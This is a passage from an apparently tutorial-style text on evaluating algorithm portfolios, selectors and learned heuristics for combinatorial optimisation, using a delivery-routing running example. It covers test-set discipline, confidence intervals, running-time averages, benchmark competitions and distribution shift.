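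Balcan and colleagues ran CPLEX on generated combinatorial auctions, half from each of two generators, with about 200 and 400 variables. The parameter, a number between 0 and 1, controls the choice of branching variable, and they measured performance by the size of the search tree. They picked a portfolio of ten settings greedily on 1,000 instances and later extended it to 20. For each setting, they trained a random forest to predict tree size from 140 features, using between 100 and 200,000 newly drawn instances. The selector ran the setting with the smallest predicted tree, and they measured the results on 10,000 test instances.

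With 200,000 training instances, the test cost kept falling as the portfolio grew to ten settings, but the training cost fell faster, so the gap between them steadily widened. With 100 and 1,000 training instances, the test cost eventually began to rise as the portfolio grew. Adding a setting never makes the oracle, which picks the best setting for each instance, worse, so the selector must have been choosing badly.

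A likely reason is that the selector takes the lowest of $\kappa$ predictions, and when the predictions are poor, the lowest is often too low. The winner of a validation contest looks too good for the same reason. Each extra setting adds another chance of this error, while the possible benefit shrinks. In the company's table, the oracle's total falls from 24 with C alone to 17 with the best pair, but only to 15 with all three. The company should therefore also choose the portfolio size on validation days, with a portfolio of one among the options.

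### Two competitions and a lucky seed

Lindauer and colleagues describe two public contests between selection systems, held in 2015 and 2017. Each used several *scenarios*, which are tables of each instance's features and each solver's performance on it, so nobody had to run a solver. The organisers held out data in different ways.

| | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 13, all public beforehand | 11, of which 8 were new |
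| Entrants submitted | a program, which the organisers trained | predictions for the test instances |
| Entrants could not see | how the data would be split | the costs on the test instances |
| Training time | 12 processor hours per scenario | unlimited |
| Splits into training and test | 10 | 1 |
| Winner's remaining gap (PAR10) | 0.34 | 0.38 |

In 2015, entrants could have tuned their programs on instances that were later used for testing, since all the data were public. The 2017 design prevented this, and the organisers also disguised the names of instances and solvers. But it relied on a single split of the data, so chance could affect the results more.

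ASAP.v2, the 2017 winner, had a remaining gap of only 0.025 on one scenario with just 100 instances. The organisers later reran it with 1,500 random seeds and found that the chance of a result that good was 0.466%. With its median score on that scenario, ASAP.v2 would have come third overall. Each scenario counted for one eleventh of the final average, so a fall of two places implies that roughly half the gap or more remained with a typical seed.

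The choice of test instances also mattered. In another scenario, selectors had to pick one of 30 machine-learning methods for each of 105 datasets. The organisers tested a simple random-forest selector on 100 random splits, each holding out a third of the datasets. It closed no more than 10% of the gap on half of the splits, and did worse than the single best method on 18%. On the split used in the competition it closed 32.5%, while the best entrant closed 22%. The oracle was only about 2% better than the single best method, so small changes in performance made large changes in the share of the gap closed.

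The evidence that selection works is much stronger than the evidence about which selector is best. The best selectors closed more than 60% of the gap on average, which is too much to attribute to one lucky scenario. But the organisers found no statistically significant difference among any of the 2015 entries, or among the best six in 2017. Extra tuning also helped little. One 2015 system improved only slightly with four times the training time, and ASAP.v2 beat its refined successor.

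### Portfolios written by language models

Portfolios of human-written algorithms rarely have more than a few dozen members. Language models can write thousands of algorithms, and several recent systems search for a whole set of heuristics at once.

*EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the goal of the search. Instead of the heuristic with the lowest average cost, it looks for a set $H$ that minimises

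$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_{h \in H} f_i(h),$$

where $f_i(h)$ is the cost of heuristic $h$ on training instance $i$. This is the oracle's training cost. In each round, a language model writes ten new heuristics, some by improving one parent and others by departing from two parents whose costs differ most across the instances. The program then picks ten of the 20 greedily. It starts with the best on average and keeps adding the one that lowers the formula most.

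The company's table shows how this differs from ranking by average. C is chosen first, with a total of 24. Adding B lowers the oracle's total to 20, but adding A lowers it to 18, so A is chosen next although it is the worst policy on average. Greedy choice is not optimal either, since A and B together would have a total of 17.

For the travelling salesman problem, Liu and colleagues searched for heuristics on 128 instances with 10 to 200 clustered cities and tested them on uniformly spread cities. The table shows how much longer the tours were, on average, than those found by LKH. EoH and FunSearch each search for one heuristic that performs well on average. "Best of ten" takes the best result from ten heuristics on each instance.

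| | 50 cities | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH, one heuristic | 14.2% | 15.4% | 16.8% | 19.4% |
| EoH, best of ten | 7.9% | 12.3% | 13.4% | 17.5% |
| FunSearch, best of ten | 9.1% | 10.5% | 12.4% | 15.7% |
| EoH-S, best of ten | 4.0% | 6.5% | 9.0% | 11.1% |

Much of the improvement over one heuristic comes from having ten attempts, so the fair comparison is with the other sets of ten. EoH-S still does clearly better than them at every size. These are oracle results, though, because nothing predicts which heuristic to run. The user has to run all ten, which is reasonable here because such heuristics are fast.

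*LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a selector in its system, InstSpecHH, which divides a problem into subclasses by five features. For online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin at once, the features include the number of items, the capacity of the bins and the order of arrival. The feature combinations give 4,500 subclasses for bin packing and 675 for vehicle routing. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the subclasses to the training set and had a language model write a heuristic for each one, using 30 training instances. They then replaced a subclass's heuristic if any of its 20 nearest neighbours had a better one.

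For bin packing, the average excess on new instances of combinations seen in training was 4.67%, compared with 10.93% for a single heuristic from EoH. The harder test used the other 30% of the combinations, for which no heuristic existed. The system finds the few nearest combinations seen in training, and a language model or a small neural network chooses among their heuristics.

| Choice of heuristic | Bin packing | Vehicle routing |
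|---|---|---|
| One EoH heuristic for everything | 10.84% | 5.36% |
| Random | 4.95% | 4.69% |
| From the nearest combination | 4.88% | 4.40% |
| By a language model | 4.78% | 4.38% |
| By a neural network | 4.62% | 4.39% |

Nearly all the gain comes from having the pool, since even random choice, presumably among the nearest candidates, gets most of it, and the learned selectors add at most a few tenths of a point. When Zhang and colleagues gave the language model more candidates, its choices first improved and then got worse, while the neural network's choices stayed about as good. Balcan and colleagues found the same trade-off.

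With a random split, almost every individual value, such as a bin capacity of 300, also occurs in the training part, and most unseen combinations have close neighbours there. The results are good evidence of interpolation within the grid, but they don't test instances outside it. Building the pool also took far more computation than the single-heuristic baseline, which needed one search. At roughly 2.8 hours per search, the 3,150 heuristics for bin packing took an estimated 9,000 hours.

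In *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026), the training instances change along with the heuristics. A grid divides instances by features such as statistics of the distances between cities, and each cell stores the best heuristic found for that kind of instance. A language model compares two heuristics and writes a program that generates instances on which one does much better than the other. Those instances enter the grid, and the model writes new heuristics to address the weaknesses they expose.

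After the search, Gungordu and colleagues build the portfolio greedily on separate validation instances. EoH-S lacks this safeguard because it picks its set on the training instances. They searched only on 50-city instances and tested on 200 instances of each size, with several layouts such as grids and rings. Every method could generate 300 heuristics, and the table averages nine runs with the same small language model.

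| | 50 cities | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EoH-S, best of five | 5.5% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| MOSAIC, best of five | 5.0% | 7.9% | 11.0% |
| MOSAIC, best of all its heuristics | 3.2% | 5.7% | 8.8% |

MOSAIC's lead is small at the training size and larger beyond it. The bottom row is the oracle over every heuristic the search produced, so a better way of picking five heuristics could gain at most about two points. In separate runs with another language model, keeping the initial instances fixed raised the average excess from 9.6% to 10.2%, while replacing the grid with an ordinary population of heuristics raised it to 13.1%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping specialists that would lose on average. Gungordu and colleagues ran these comparisons on the first 100 test instances of each size, so any design choice based on them would make the test results slightly optimistic.

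## Estimating performance with the test set

The delivery company chose its policy using days 601 to 800 and has not yet used days 801 to 1,000. Its engineers now freeze the policy, including its code, weights, settings and time limit, and run it on those 200 days. The average excess length is their estimate of the expected cost.

The estimate is fair because the test days had no influence on the policy. This holds for any method, as long as no earlier decision depended on a test instance. Those decisions include the choice of time limit, performance measure and which instances to count.

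*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* recommends running the chosen configuration on the test set, along with the solver's default for comparison. The company's equivalent of the default is the routing program it uses today. If the engineers are disappointed with the new policy and go back to improve it, days 801 to 1,000 become validation days, and the next version needs a test on days 1,001 and later.

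### How people break the rule

A common mistake is to report the best of several runs. Suppose the policy's random choices add a standard deviation of 2 points to its excess on any one day. The engineers run it over all 200 days with ten seeds and report the lowest of the ten averages. Seed noise gives each average a standard error of $2/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.14$ points. The lowest of ten is on average about 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the reported figure is about 0.2 points too low. Picking among ten different candidates by their test scores is worse, and it biases the winner's test score for the same reason that its validation score is biased.

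Keeping the best of ten routes *for each day* is legitimate if the company will run the policy ten times every morning and drive the shortest route. The report then has to describe this procedure as the method and include all ten runs in the computing time.

Another mistake is to remove hard instances after seeing the results. If the policy averages 4.0% over the 200 days and 15% on ten days with snow, dropping those ten lowers the average to 3.4%, but the company will still have to deliver in the snow. Excluding some days, such as those when the depot was closed, is harmless if the engineers wrote the rule down before the test and the rule doesn't depend on how well any method did.

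Dropping instances that hit the time limit can distort a comparison of solvers. Removing those that no method solved keeps the order of the methods' average times, because each method's total time falls by the same amount. However, it makes the relative differences between the averages larger. Removing instances that only the new method failed to solve can reverse the order.

A comparison can also be unfair when the test set is clean. If the engineers tune the new method and leave the baseline at its default settings, the new method may win only because it was tuned. Eggensperger and colleagues note that a solver's default settings are sometimes worse than settings drawn at random. Tuning alone made CPLEX at least twice as fast on most of the collections described earlier, so a new method that is twice as fast as an untuned solver may have no advantage over a tuned one. Before the test, the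 company should tune its current routing program on the same 800 days and with the same budget as the new method.

### How precise the average is

Suppose the new policy's excess averages 4.0% on the test days, with a standard deviation of 4 points from day to day. As with the 200 validation days, the standard error of the average is 0.28 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, or about ±0.55 points, so the expected excess is probably between 3.4% and 4.6%.

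The company mostly wants to know whether the policy beats its current program, which averages 4.5%. If the excesses of the two methods on the same day have correlation $\rho$ and both have standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the difference between their averages over $n$ days is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

If the engineers ran the two methods on separate sets of 200 days, $\rho$ would be 0 and the interval for the difference would be ±0.78, so the measured advantage of 0.5 points could easily be luck. If they run both methods on the same 200 days and the correlation is 0.9, the interval is ±0.25, so the new policy is better by somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75 points. Without pairing, they would need 2,000 days for each method to get the same precision.

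The engineers compute the paired interval by subtracting one method's cost from the other's on each day and treating the 200 differences as one sample. The separate intervals for the two methods, 3.4 to 4.6 and 3.9 to 5.1, overlap, so a reader who saw only those might wrongly conclude that there was no difference between the methods in the test.

We can use the same arithmetic before testing to work out how small a difference the test can detect. If the paired differences have standard deviation $s$, about $(2.8\,s/d)^2$ instances give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ with a 95% interval. Here $s$ is 1.8 points, so detecting a difference of half a point takes about 100 days, and a quarter of a point takes about 400. With 200 days, the company can detect a difference of about 0.35 points with the same 80% chance.

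These intervals treat the days as independent. If each day's difference had a correlation of 0.3 with the next day's, decaying geometrically at longer lags, the variance of the mean difference would be about 1.9 times as large and the interval would widen from ±0.25 to ±0.34. A simple remedy is to average the differences within each week and compute the interval from the 29 weekly averages.

The intervals also apply only to one frozen network. If the company retrains every month, it needs an estimate of the training recipe's average performance. Suppose the expected costs of networks trained with different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the company tests only one network, more test days won't reduce this uncertainty. Averaging the costs of five networks reduces it to 0.13 points.

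### More instances or more runs

For a randomised method, the engineers also have to decide how to spend a fixed number of runs. Mauro Birattari answered this in 2004. Write the cost of run $r$ on instance $i$ as

$$Y_{ir} = \mu + b_i + w_{ir},$$

where $\mu$ is the expected cost, $b_i$ is how much harder instance $i$ is than average, and $w_{ir}$ is the luck of the seed. Let $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_W$ be the standard deviations of $b_i$ and $w_{ir}$. In an average over $N$ instances with $R$ runs each, there are $N$ independent values of $b_i$ and $NR$ independent values of $w_{ir}$, so the variance is

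$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{NR}.$$

If the total number of runs $NR$ is fixed, the second term is the same however the engineers divide the runs. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, so the best plan is one run on each of as many instances as possible. With $\sigma_B = 4$, $\sigma_W = 2$ and 200 runs, the standard errors are:

| Instances | Runs on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
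| 200 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.91 |

Ten runs on each of 20 days measure those 20 days very precisely, but the company wants to know about other days.

Birattari assumed an unlimited supply of instances. *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration* proves that when the supply is limited, the best plan is to spread the runs as evenly as possible, so that the numbers of runs on any two instances differ by at most one. In tests on recorded running times of 500 configurations in each of four tuning problems, spreading the runs evenly gave smaller errors than doing five runs at a time on randomly picked instances or drawing instances at random with repetition. The advantage was largest when there were few runs. Hutter and colleagues built a similar rule into ParamILS, which repeats an instance only when there are more runs to do than instances.

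Once every instance has had a run, extra seeds make a single method's average only slightly more precise. Running the policy five times on each of the 200 days reduces the standard error only from 0.32 to 0.29. Extra seeds can help much more in a paired comparison, because the difficulty of the day mostly cancels out, leaving the seed noise. If the day effects $b_i$ of two such policies have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of their difference is 0.22 with one run per day and 0.13 with five. Adding 400 days with one run each would also give 0.13, with fewer runs in total, but the company doesn't have those days. Eggensperger and colleagues also advise using several seeds per instance when test instances are few.

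*Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms* (2019) criticises Birattari's plan for giving very little information about how a method behaves on each individual instance, and for not considering statistical power. Anyone who wants to know whether a policy fails on a particular kind of day, or to label days for training a selector, needs repeated runs on the same days. One run per day is not enough to estimate $\sigma_W$, but the engineers could estimate it by repeating the runs on ten validation days a few times.

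### Averages for running times

Running times are harder to summarise than excess lengths. A solver may finish most instances in seconds and run for days on a few, so researchers set a time limit and never learn how long the runs they stop would have taken. PAR-$k$ counts every run that reaches the time limit $T$ as $kT$ seconds. PAR10 is the usual choice in algorithm selection, where, according to *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021), a selector should avoid unsolved instances "by all means".

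*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) checks whether the factor $k$ affects its own results. It compares three methods for learning automata on 240 generated instances, with a 300-second limit.

| Method | Solved | PAR1 | PAR2 | PAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOT | 89 | 196 | 385 | 1,895 |
| TCT | 175 | 96 | 178 | 828 |
| CL | 213 | 54 | 88 | 358 |

The order is the same in every column. CL left 27 instances unsolved, and these contribute $27 \times 3{,}000/240 = 337.5$ of its 358 seconds, so the failure count almost entirely determines its PAR10. This count is noisy. If the 240 instances are independent draws, the 95% interval around 358 is roughly ±120 seconds.

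Research on exact solvers more often uses the *shifted geometric mean*,

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(t_i+s)\Big) - s,$$

where $t_i$ is the time on instance $i$ and $s$ is the shift. Taking logarithms makes ratios count instead of seconds, so a few very slow instances don't determine the result. Without the shift, very fast ones could: a solver that takes 0.01 seconds instead of 0.1 would gain as much as one that takes 10 minutes instead of 100. With a shift of 10 seconds, the first difference almost disappears. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) calls this average the current standard for that reason. The size of the shift is a choice. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), on tuning MILP solvers, uses 10 seconds, and *A parallel pull labelling algorithm for the resource constrained shortest path problem* (2025) uses 1 second.

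The choice of average can greatly affect a comparison between solvers. In an invented example, two solvers run on five instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance. Solver A takes 1, 2, 10 and 100 seconds on the first four and fails on the fifth. Solver B takes 20, 30, 60, 200 and 800 seconds.

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Instances solved | 4 | 5 |
| Mean time over solved instances | 28 | 222 |
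| PAR1 | 223 | 222 |
| PAR10 | 2,023 | 222 |
| Shifted geometric mean (10 s), failure counted as 1,000 s | 39 | 97 |

A is eight times faster than B by one average and nine times slower by another. Someone with mostly easy instances and a fallback for the rest would prefer A, while someone who must solve every instance needs B. The mean over solved instances is the hardest to defend because it leaves out the one instance on which A did worst, so the means for A and B cover different instances. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* nevertheless describes it as a common way of handling failures, usually reported with the number of unsolved instances.

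Reversals like this happen in real contests. The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR2 with a limit of 5,000 seconds. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, recomputed the 2023 results with other limits and penalties. At 5,000 seconds the official winner was best for every penalty factor they tried, but with PAR2 and a limit below about 1,000 seconds, the fourth-placed solver was best. They suggest that a user who doesn't know how much time will be available could choose the fourth-placed solver, because it is never far behind the best. They found only two solvers, in 8th and 16th place, that the winner beats under any sensible measure, because it had solved at least as many instances as they had at every moment.

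The contest described in *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023) officially ranked solvers by the number of benchmarks they solved. The solver Drifters ranks lower under PAR2 because it spent 100 seconds preparing each benchmark before solving it. The organisers point out that its developers would not have done this if PAR2 had been the official measure. Developers adapt to the measure they expect, so ranking their solvers again under a different one can be unfair to them. Researchers should therefore fix the measure before anyone develops a method, or at the latest before the test.

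A single extreme result is a poor summary of performance. *A parallel pull labelling algorithm for the resource constrained shortest path problem* reports that its improvements together gave a 274-fold speedup on the instance that benefited most, but the typical speedup was about fourfold.

### Bootstrap intervals and tied solvers

The formula of 1.96 standard errors works badly when a few time-outs dominate the average. The *bootstrap* instead draws $n$ instances at random with replacement from the $n$ test instances, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and recomputes the average. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the 95% confidence interval. To compare two solvers, we resample the instances and use both solvers' times on each one, which keeps the times paired.

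Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023), in *Competitions in AI*, tested how much the ranking in the main track of the 2016 SAT Competition, with 29 solvers and 500 instances, depended on the choice of instances. When they removed one instance at a time, the ranking changed for 164 of the 500 instances, and the order of the top three changed for 36. In 10,000 bootstrap samples, 16 different solvers came first at least once, and the official winner came first in only 38% of the samples.

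Fawcett and colleagues then tested which solvers could be distinguished from the winner. For each rival, they counted the share of samples in which the winner's score was no better than the rival's. With 28 rivals, some low shares will occur by chance, so they used Holm's correction, which requires the lowest share to be below 0.05/28, or 0.18%, the next below 0.05/27, and so on. Seventeen solvers tied for first place. The 500 instances could not separate these 17, though they may not have been equally good. A track with 5,000 instances had a single clear winner.

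How to resample the test set depends on the claim. In planning competitions, each of 14 domains supplies 20 instances, and Fawcett and colleagues drew 20 instances from each domain in every sample. This estimates how the ranking would change with new instances from the same 14 domains. A claim about new domains would require resampling whole domains, and the interval would then be based on only 14 domains.

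The bootstrap only resamples observed results, so it can't account for failures that did not occur in the test. If a solver times out on one instance in 200 on average, a test set of 200 instances will contain no time-outs 37% of the time. With a limit of 300 seconds, such a test set would miss the roughly 15 seconds that time-outs add to the solver's PAR10.

### The machine is part of the measurement

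As described earlier, Eggensperger and colleagues tuned three satisfiability solvers on Amazon's cloud and on a university cluster, and a different solver came first on each. Lingeling came last on both, though on the cluster its PAR10 was only 15 seconds above the winner's. Scores can be compared only within one system. The exact scores are also uncertain, because each comes from the best of 12 tuning runs and the researchers lacked the computing time to repeat the experiment on Amazon. Still, anyone who claims that one of these solvers is the fastest needs to say which machine they used.

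Smaller details can also change measured running times. Eggensperger and colleagues measured differences of up to 20% in a solver's running time because one script passed it the full path of the instance file and another passed a shorter, relative path. The solver took the same number of search steps, but it stored its command line in memory, and the length of the path changed how well its data fitted the processor's cache. In other experiments, hundreds of runs wrote to a shared file system at once, which slowed individual runs a hundredfold.

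They recommend measuring processor time instead of elapsed time for programs that use one processor, writing temporary files to the local disk, and using a tested external program to stop runs at the time limit. One program that reported time-outs without stopping the solver left so many runs going in the background that four of five machines froze. Alternating the two methods on each instance also helps, because a temporary slowdown then affects both.

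### How much peeking inflates scores

Two studies from 2026 measured how much scores improve when information from held-out data leaks into model development. Both studied classifiers for tabular data, not solvers, so their figures don't transfer to running times or route lengths. They use AUC, the chance that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, and 1 point here means 0.01 of AUC.

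Roth (2026, *Which Leakage Types Matter?*) compared correct and faulty versions of the procedures below on up to 2,047 datasets. Choosing among model settings by their held-out scores raised the reported AUC by 4.0 points on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 4.5. Each increased the score on 92% of the datasets. Using held-out data to decide when to stop training added 0.8 points. Computing the averages used for rescaling from all the data, which textbooks warn about, made almost no difference.

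Most of the gain from peeking came from noise, and the gain shrank as the datasets grew. Seed-picking no longer helped at 5,000 rows. Choosing among settings still helped a little at 100,000 rows, because some settings really were better. The typical dataset had about 1,900 rows. Many solver test sets have only 50 to 500 instances, but solver settings often differ by much more than classifiers do. Roth also found that 95% intervals calculated with the usual formula from five-fold cross-validation contained the true value only about 55% of the time. The formula treats the folds as independent, although their training sets overlap, so the company shouldn't use it on its rolling splits.

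Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, studied leaks into training and data preparation rather than model choice, using 600 paired runs on eight datasets. Replacing each category with its average label, calculated with the test labels included, raised AUC most, by 2.4 points. Choosing features with all the labels raised it by 1.9 points, and copying a fifth of the test rows into the training set raised it by 1.5. As in the earlier results, rescaling with all the data had no visible effect. The copied rows raised AUC by 2.6 points for random forests and 0.7 for logistic regression, which fits the earlier argument that flexible models have more room to memorise. The intervals are wide, from 0.6 to 4.9 points for the largest effect, because Sharma treated the eight datasets as independent, not the 600 runs.

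### Repeated use of public benchmarks

A whole field can overfit a test set even if each researcher follows the rule. Suppose 20 teams each develop a routing policy and test it once on the same 200 public days, and all 20 policies are equally good. Each team's estimate is unbiased. But other researchers will remember the best score, which will be about 0.5 points too low if the scores are independent, or 0.2 points if their correlation is 0.9. Later teams then build on the winning policy's ideas, so the public days influence new designs even though nobody trained on them.

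Measurements of this effect on solver benchmarks are hard to find, so its size is uncertain. The clearest protection is to test on new instances. The SAT Competition, for example, runs submitted solvers on typically 300 to 600 instances that entrants have not seen.

Changing benchmarks has a disadvantage too. Eggensperger and colleagues complain that nearly every new paper on algorithm configuration uses new benchmarks, which makes progress hard to see and gives each author new chances to make mistakes. They recommend AClib, an open library of 326 well-tested tuning benchmarks. For problems with a generator, researchers can keep the benchmark comparable and still test on new instances by keeping the public generator and its settings and drawing the test instances after they have frozen the method.

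### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to judge a test from the report alone. The report should state:

1. Where the test instances came from, how they relate to the training instances, and how many independent groups they form. The company would write "200 consecutive days after the last validation day, one city".
2. When the developers froze the method, and every earlier occasion on which anyone ran anything on the test instances.
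3. How many candidates the developers compared, and on which instances they chose the winner.
4. The version and settings of each baseline, and how much tuning it received.
5. The number of runs and seeds per instance, and whether the result describes one trained network or an average over several.
6. The performance measure, with its time limit, penalty and shift, and whether the developers fixed these before the test. Results under a second measure show whether the ranking depends on the choice.
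7. The number of time-outs, crashes and invalid solutions, how the average counts them, and any excluded instances with the reason.
8. The average difference from the baseline with its paired interval, and how the authors computed it. For the company this is "0.5 points better, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.75, days treated as independent".
9. The worst results as well as the average, such as the ten days with the largest excess.
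10. The machine, the number of runs in parallel, whether the times are processor or elapsed time, and whether they include preparation such as computing features.
11. Where to find the cost of every method on every instance, so that others can apply their own time limit or average.

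## Testing on larger and different instances

The test on days 801 to 1,000 estimates the delivery company's excess length on days like those in its records. Suppose the company then wins a contract that gives its drivers 50% more stops a day. The policy could do badly on those days even if the engineers split the data, selected the policy and tested it without a mistake, because none of their instances were that large.

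### Two failures and two test sets

Let $P$ be the distribution of the training instances and $Q$ the distribution of the instances on which the company will use the policy. For a policy $a$ with training cost $\hat C(a)$,

$$C_Q(a) = \hat C(a) + \big[C_P(a) - \hat C(a)\big] + \big[C_Q(a) - C_P(a)\big].$$

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which shrinks with more training instances from $P$. The second bracket is the effect of *distribution shift*, which could remain even if the company had a million recorded days. An ordinary test set cannot reveal this effect, because its instances come from $P$ and do not show how the policy performs on $Q$. A user who sees only bad routes cannot tell whether the generalisation gap or distribution shift caused them.

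The engineers can tell by using two test sets, one *matched* to the training distribution and one *shifted*. The matched set is the 200 test days. For the shifted set, they enlarge those days by 50%, using the method already described for validation days. The table gives invented results as average excess length.

| | Training days | Ordinary test days | Enlarged test days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the recorded days | 2.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
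| Same recipe, trained on enlarged days | | | 5.0% |
| Current routing program | | 4.5% | 5.5% |

The generalisation gap is 1.7 points, and the shift adds another 5. Based on the earlier learning curve, doubling the number of recorded days would improve results on ordinary days by about 0.3 points, but the shift is the larger problem.

Larger days may also be harder for any policy of this type. The second row shows that a policy trained on enlarged days still has an excess of 5.0%, so training on days of the wrong size explains 4 of the 5 points and the extra difficulty explains the other. If retraining takes too long, the engineers can instead estimate the extra difficulty using a method that did not learn from the data, such as the current program, which also gets one point worse on the enlarged days.

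The two brackets are partly connected. A policy that has overfitted to a few training instances often does even worse on unfamiliar ones, so more data from $P$ can also help on $Q$, as it did for the plain network on double-sized instances in the AdaSolver experiments.

Manchanda, Michel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization Heuristics*, give tables of this kind for a neural network that builds travelling salesman tours city by city. They trained one copy of the network on each of several distributions and tested every copy on 5,000 instances from each distribution. Each table entry is the average percentage by which the tours exceed the optimal length.

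| Trained on | Tested on | Matched test | Shifted test | Network trained on the shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cities | 100 cities | 0.08 | 22.6 | 2.3 |
| 50 cities | 100 cities | 0.52 | 2.95 | 2.3 |
| Evenly spread cities | 3 clusters | 1.5 | 32.2 | 1.9 |
| Evenly spread cities | 6 clusters | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Coordinates from 0 to 1 | Coordinates from 0 to 10 | 1.5 | 292 | 1.5 |

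The matched results are all good and don't predict which shifts will do harm. Most of the loss from 50 to 100 cities occurs because larger problems are harder for this network, while the loss from 20 to 100 comes almost entirely from training at the wrong size. The failure in the last row is the most extreme and the easiest to fix. Multiplying every coordinate by ten doesn't change the best tour, so rescaling each map before passing it to the network would remove the failure without retraining.

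### Larger instances

Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to imitate strong branching, and many later papers on learned branching use it as a baseline. For each of the four MILP families from the earlier branching experiments, they trained it on 100,000 decisions from 10,000 small instances. They then ran it on 20 new instances of each size, with five seeds and a one-hour limit. The table shows the network's mean solving time divided by that of SCIP's default rule, so a value below 1 means the network was faster.

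| Family | Training size | Twice the size | Three or four times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Facility location | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Maximum independent set | 0.73 | 1.74 | 0.99 |

The network kept its advantage in three families, though the advantage was smallest at the largest size. On independent set, the network was faster than the default rule at the training size but much slower at twice that size. The 0.99 in the last column is misleading because an unsolved run counts as one hour with no further penalty. The default rule solved 42 of the 100 runs at the largest size, and the network solved only 29. On still larger "huge" instances, the network trained on small instances performed worse, but one trained on medium instances did well again.

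Training on large instances would have taken too much computation because strong branching solves two linear programs for every candidate variable before each split. On set covering, it took 17 seconds per instance at the training size and 411 seconds at twice that size. At four times the training size, it finished none of the instances within an hour.

Routing networks had the same difficulty without any expert to imitate. In *Learning TSP Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Joshi, Cappart and colleagues (2021) trained a network by trial and error on 12.8 million tours of 200 cities for about 500 hours. It could not beat furthest insertion, a simple rule that repeatedly takes the city furthest from the partial tour and inserts it where it adds the least length. A network trained on 20 to 50 cities did better on 200 cities than the one trained on 200. This limits what a comparison with a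 retrained policy can show, since a policy trained on the right distribution may perform badly only because its training stopped too soon.

For most of their experiments, Joshi and colleagues trained on 20 to 50 cities and tested on every multiple of ten up to 200. Several design choices made no difference at the training sizes but a large difference on bigger maps. One was how each layer of the network combines the signals from a city's neighbours, which it can do by adding them up, averaging them or taking the largest. All three methods worked equally well up to 50 cities. On larger maps, adding the signals up did worse than ignoring the neighbours altogether, because a city has more neighbours there and the sums become larger than any in training.

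Gasse and colleagues had a similar experience but a different outcome. On small set covering instances, their averaging and summing networks both took between 6.6 and 6.7 seconds, but on the largest instances the summing network was up to 7% faster. The better choice therefore depends on the problem, and a test set matched to the training instances could not have identified it in either case.

### FrontierCO

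Routing networks now train on much larger maps, some with 10,000 cities, and test maps have grown even faster. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 learned methods with the best human-designed solvers on eight problems. The training instances come from synthetic generators, and the test instances come from public libraries and competitions. Each problem has an easy set, which the best conventional solvers can now handle, and a hard set of open or very demanding instances. The largest travelling salesman instance has 10 million cities. Every method had one hour per instance on one processor core, and the neural methods also had a graphics processor.

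The gap is the difference between the values of the solution found and the best known one, divided by the larger of the two. A tour twice as long as the best known one scores 50%, and a method that returns no valid solution scores 100%. The table gives the average gap for the best method of each type, with the easy set before the slash and the hard set after it. The neural methods include learned components inside conventional solvers. The last column covers algorithms that a language model wrote.

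| Problem | Human-designed | Neural | Written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum independent set | 1.5 / 2.7 | 6.3 / 5.2 | 1.3 / 4.0 |
| Minimum dominating set | 0.0 / 0.6 | 66 / 100 | 6.2 / 5.7 |
| Travelling salesman | 0.03 / 2.9 | 2.5 / 21 | 5.7 / 32 |
| Vehicle routing | 0.1 / 6.7 | 2.0 / 11 | 3.9 / 6.5 |
| Facility location | 0.0 / 0.01 | 3.2 / 55 | 7.3 / 7.4 |
| Choosing a fixed number of depots | 0.5 / 0.3 | 43 / 100 | 2.8 / 71 |
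| Job-shop scheduling | 0.0 / 0.01 | 13 / 1.0 | 5.1 / 1.1 |
| Steiner tree (cheapest connecting network) | 0.0 / 0.5 | 14 / 13 | 8.3 / 5.8 |

Choosing the best learned method in each cell after the test biases the comparison in favour of the learned methods, yet they still trail in almost every cell. They lead in only two, both with programs written by a language model, and neither lead is convincing. On hard vehicle routing, the lead is 6.5% against 6.7%, averaged over ten instances whose costs vary by about 2.5 points.

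Feng and colleagues' first explanation is distribution shift. Earlier papers trained and tested on synthetic maps of one size, and a routing network called LEHD came within 0.72% of the best tours under those conditions. Its gap is 10% on the easy set and 77% on the hard one. Their second explanation is scale. LEHD builds a tour one city at a time, so the largest map needs 10 million runs of its network, and some neural methods ran out of memory on four of the eight problems.

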